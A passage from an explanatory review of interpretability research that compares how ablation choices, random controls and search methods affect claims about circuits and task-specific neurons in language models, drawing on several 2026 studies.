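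That paper also describes two errors that random controls don't fix. The first is zeroing numbers after a transformer layer has mixed its heads' outputs through a matrix, when the numbers no longer belong to one head. A common shortcut evidently does this. Its ranking of heads was almost uncorrelated with the correct one (0.057), and the two rankings had no heads in common in their top fives. The second error is testing whether ablation harms performance on a task the model always fails. GPT-2's accuracy on an arithmetic task was 0%, so no ablation could lower it, and ablating any set of heads would have seemed harmless.

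### Five tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues turned such comparisons into statistical tests, each with a null hypothesis, an assumption that researchers keep unless the data clearly contradict it. They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four circuits from trained models: IOI, greater-than, the circuit that completes Python documentation, and an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

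| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the data must | Circuits from trained models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Circuit and model outperform each other about equally often | Not contradict it | None |
| Independence | After the circuit's removal, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Not contradict it | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing 90% of random added edges | Not contradict it | Induction, possibly documentation |
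| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Contradict it | All four, up to some size of random circuit |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Contradict it | All four or three, depending on the random circuits |

Both Tracr circuits passed the first three tests, as they should. But the null hypothesis in those tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a small or noisy dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. A circuit passes the other two tests only if there is enough evidence in its favor.

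The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but ignores by how much. This share ranged from 3% of inputs for induction to 24% for IOI. The mismatched circuit from the earlier two-prompt example would therefore pass, because its logit difference is lower than the model's on one prompt (0 versus 4) and higher on the other (4.5 versus 0.5).

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit's edges with edges they assumed were useless. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the change in the score, assuming that random paths contribute nothing. Many edges in the published circuits mattered no more than these random ones. Removing about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit, or a fifth from the IOI circuit, barely changed the circuit's faithfulness. The documentation circuit probably fails the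 minimality test. The paper's main text counts it as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges matter more than the random ones.

#### What random circuits can rule out

Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by joining random paths from input to output until they had enough edges. They drew 100 random circuits for each comparison, and a circuit must beat at least 96 of them to pass at their 5% significance level.

 

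The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, which usually still lack some of the edges that matter. The documentation and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

The result of a partial necessity test depends on where the random circuits are drawn from. Removing each of the four published circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. That test is fairly easy to pass, because the random circuits can't contain any of the published circuit's edges. The documentation circuit failed the test when it was compared with random circuits of equal size drawn from the whole model.

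The replacement value also matters. With replacement activations from altered prompts, removing either the greater-than circuit or the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, so no random circuit could do more damage than these just by being larger. With zeros as replacements, the published circuits' advantage shrank steadily as the random circuits grew. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

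A circuit that outperforms random circuits is more than an arbitrary piece of the network, but it may not be specific to the task, because components that the model needs for all text would also outperform random ones.

### Ablating another task's circuit

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated each task's circuit while the model performed other tasks. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion weights on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

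They scored each model's parts with EAP-IG, the gradient method used in the resampling experiments, and with relevance patching (RelP), which modifies the gradient to approximate real patches better. On each of 1,000 prompts, they kept the top-scoring 10% of parts. A task's circuit consists of the parts kept on at least half of the prompts. They did this once for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once for single MLP neurons.

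#### Necessity relative to a control

Li and Subramani zero-ablated each circuit and compared the result with a random control from outside it, which was meant to have the same number of parts of each type:

necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) ÷ accuracy of intact model

Their separate experiment on OLMo-2-1B shows what this changes. At two late points in its training, the model answered 93% to 98% of the colour questions correctly. Ablating a circuit built from the top 30% of components lowered this to between 28% and 30%, and ablating a control lowered it to between 38% and 63%. With values of 95%, 29% and 50%, chosen from these ranges for illustration,

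necessity = (50 − 29) ÷ 95 = 0.22

With the top 30% of components, ablating the circuit caused a 66-point drop, but ablating the control caused a 45-point drop, so only the 21-point difference is evidence about this particular circuit. With the top 10%, ablating the control did as much damage as ablating the circuit.

Some of the published circuits contain too many MLP blocks for a control from outside the circuit to match them in type. Under EAP-IG, the component circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves none for the control. The other EAP-IG component circuits of this size contain more than half of their model's MLP blocks, so their controls can't have included as many. If attention heads replaced the missing blocks, the comparison overstates the circuits' necessity, because a single head probably matters less than a single MLP block.

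#### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani also measured reuse and a specificity gap. Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus its average loss when they ablate each of the other five tasks' circuits. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and 55 on average without another task's, the gap is 5 points.

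| Circuits | Median reuse | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means | Gap in points, zeros | Gap in points, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Component circuits recur from prompt to prompt, but ablating a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across prompts.

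MLP blocks explain much of the overlap between different tasks' circuits. EAP-IG ranks many of them near the top whatever the task, and in the two Gemma models they make up more than 90% of the component circuits. The circuits for Boolean logic and IOI in these models are identical. A list of all the MLP blocks in a model would also recur perfectly without being specific to any task, so high reuse is weak evidence that a circuit describes a task.

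Some components appear in only one task's circuit. Li and Subramani ablated these separately, and for most tasks this harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so overlap may only mean that both tasks need the same general components. Earlier researchers had taken overlap as a sign of a shared algorithm after finding that IOI and a related task share 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 medium.

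Low necessity is also ambiguous. Ablating the IOI neuron circuits left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated the test in Gemma-2-2B with learned features, which are directions that a separate network extracts from the activations. Ablating the 256 features common to at least half of the IOI prompts again had no effect on accuracy. But ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features made the right name more than 160,000 times less probable. They infer that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. That seems plausible, though the per-prompt ablations also removed several times as many features.

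#### Disagreement between search methods

The component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. For circuits of equal size, these indices would mean sharing about 37% and 72% of their components, respectively. Anyone comparing circuits from two papers could therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

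Part of the disagreement may come from the direction of the patch. Li and Subramani set up RelP, but not EAP-IG, to estimate the effect of restoring clean activations in a corrupted run. The two methods can therefore disagree even if both are accurate.

#### Repeating the test with mean ablation

The table's results barely depend on the replacement value. Across all pairs of tasks, the correlation between accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation was 0.97 for component circuits, 0.86 for EAP-IG neuron circuits and 0.80 for RelP neuron circuits. The clearest change was in the necessity of the two Llama models' RelP neuron circuits, which fell from just under 0.5 to below 0.4.

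This rules out zero ablation as the sole cause of the contrast between components and neurons. But Li and Subramani ablated the same circuits both times, so the rerun doesn't test the search that found them. The choice of search method made a much larger difference.

### Modularity under three kinds of ablation

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, also found neurons that mattered mainly for one kind of task, in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They grouped 46 tasks into four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning), based on the brain networks that support similar tasks in humans. For each task, they used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of neurons, then ablated them during every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5%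 on tasks in other domains.

Each domain's set of neurons is the same fraction of the model, so general damage can't explain this difference. Han and colleagues also ran the search on GPT-2 small, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. In that model, the search separated language from the other domains but found little division among the kinds of reasoning, which suggests that the prompts alone don't create the pattern.

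Their main experiment replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a version of the prompt with a different answer. They repeated it in Qwen2.5-32B using means and zeros instead. Each cell below gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Alternative prompt | Mean | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
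| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The loss within a domain is larger in every cell, so the qualitative finding holds for all three replacements, but the size of the loss varies. Replacing physical-reasoning neurons with values from an alternative prompt lowers accuracy eight times as much as replacing them with means, presumably because those values support a wrong answer. The order of the domains also changes. Formal reasoning loses the most accuracy under mean ablation, and language loses the most under zero ablation. Whether one domain appears to depend more on its neurons than another can therefore vary with the ablation.

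Specificity also depends on the number of neurons. With alternative prompts, when Han and colleagues ablated the top 0.05% of neurons, the loss within a domain was 12.9 times the loss in other domains, but only 2.6 times when they ablated the top 5%. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits also became less specific as they grew.

Some of the shared neurons may help to produce a type of answer rather than contribute to the reasoning. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, and tasks in one domain often require similar answers, such as numbers in arithmetic and code. They also combined scores over all of a task's prompts, so their results don't show whether the same neurons matter on each prompt. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits did badly in that respect.

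### When mean ablation and patching disagree

A set of neurons can beat random controls in one test and hardly differ from them in another. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained six linear classifiers, one for each of six text generators, to tell human from AI-written text using the internal states of BERT, an older language model. Each classifier reads 9,216 numbers, which they call neurons, and a selection procedure picked 53 to 92 of them.

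Setting the selected neurons to their means lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five generators, too little to establish necessity. For Cohere's model, accuracy fell by 1.06 points, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald then tried "reverse patching", replacing the selected neurons' values on AI-written texts with their values on human texts about similar material. This changed the verdict to "human" for 0.65% to 5.74% of the AI texts, 7 to 12 times as often as patching the same number of random neurons. Based on these results, they describe the neurons as partially necessary.

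They explain the weak effect of mean ablation by redundancy, since thousands of other neurons carry similar information. Mean ablation and reverse patching also disagree because they use different replacement values. Suppose a score above 0 means "AI", and a text scores 0.8, of which the selected neurons supply 0.5. The classifier's inputs are standardised to have a mean of 0, so mean ablation removes the 0.5 and leaves 0.3, which is still "AI". Reverse patching uses values from a human text, which might contribute −0.5, giving a score of −0.2 and changing the verdict. It therefore removes evidence for "AI" and adds evidence for "human", and only the removal bears directly on necessity.

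Patching in the other direction, from AI texts into human ones, changed 1.07% to 8.15% of verdicts, or 10 to 16 times the random rate. Blicharz and Grunwald call the neurons sufficient, although the verdict stayed the same for more than 90% of the human texts. Classifiers trained on only the most consistently selected neurons reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, which is better evidence of sufficiency.

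The random control matches the number of neurons but not how heavily the classifier weights them, so a set chosen for its usefulness to a similar classifier has a built-in advantage. Both interventions also change only the classifier's inputs after BERT has finished running, so changing a neuron from an early layer has no effect on later layers. The experiments therefore test which neuron values the classifier relies on, and BERT itself might not use them in the same way.
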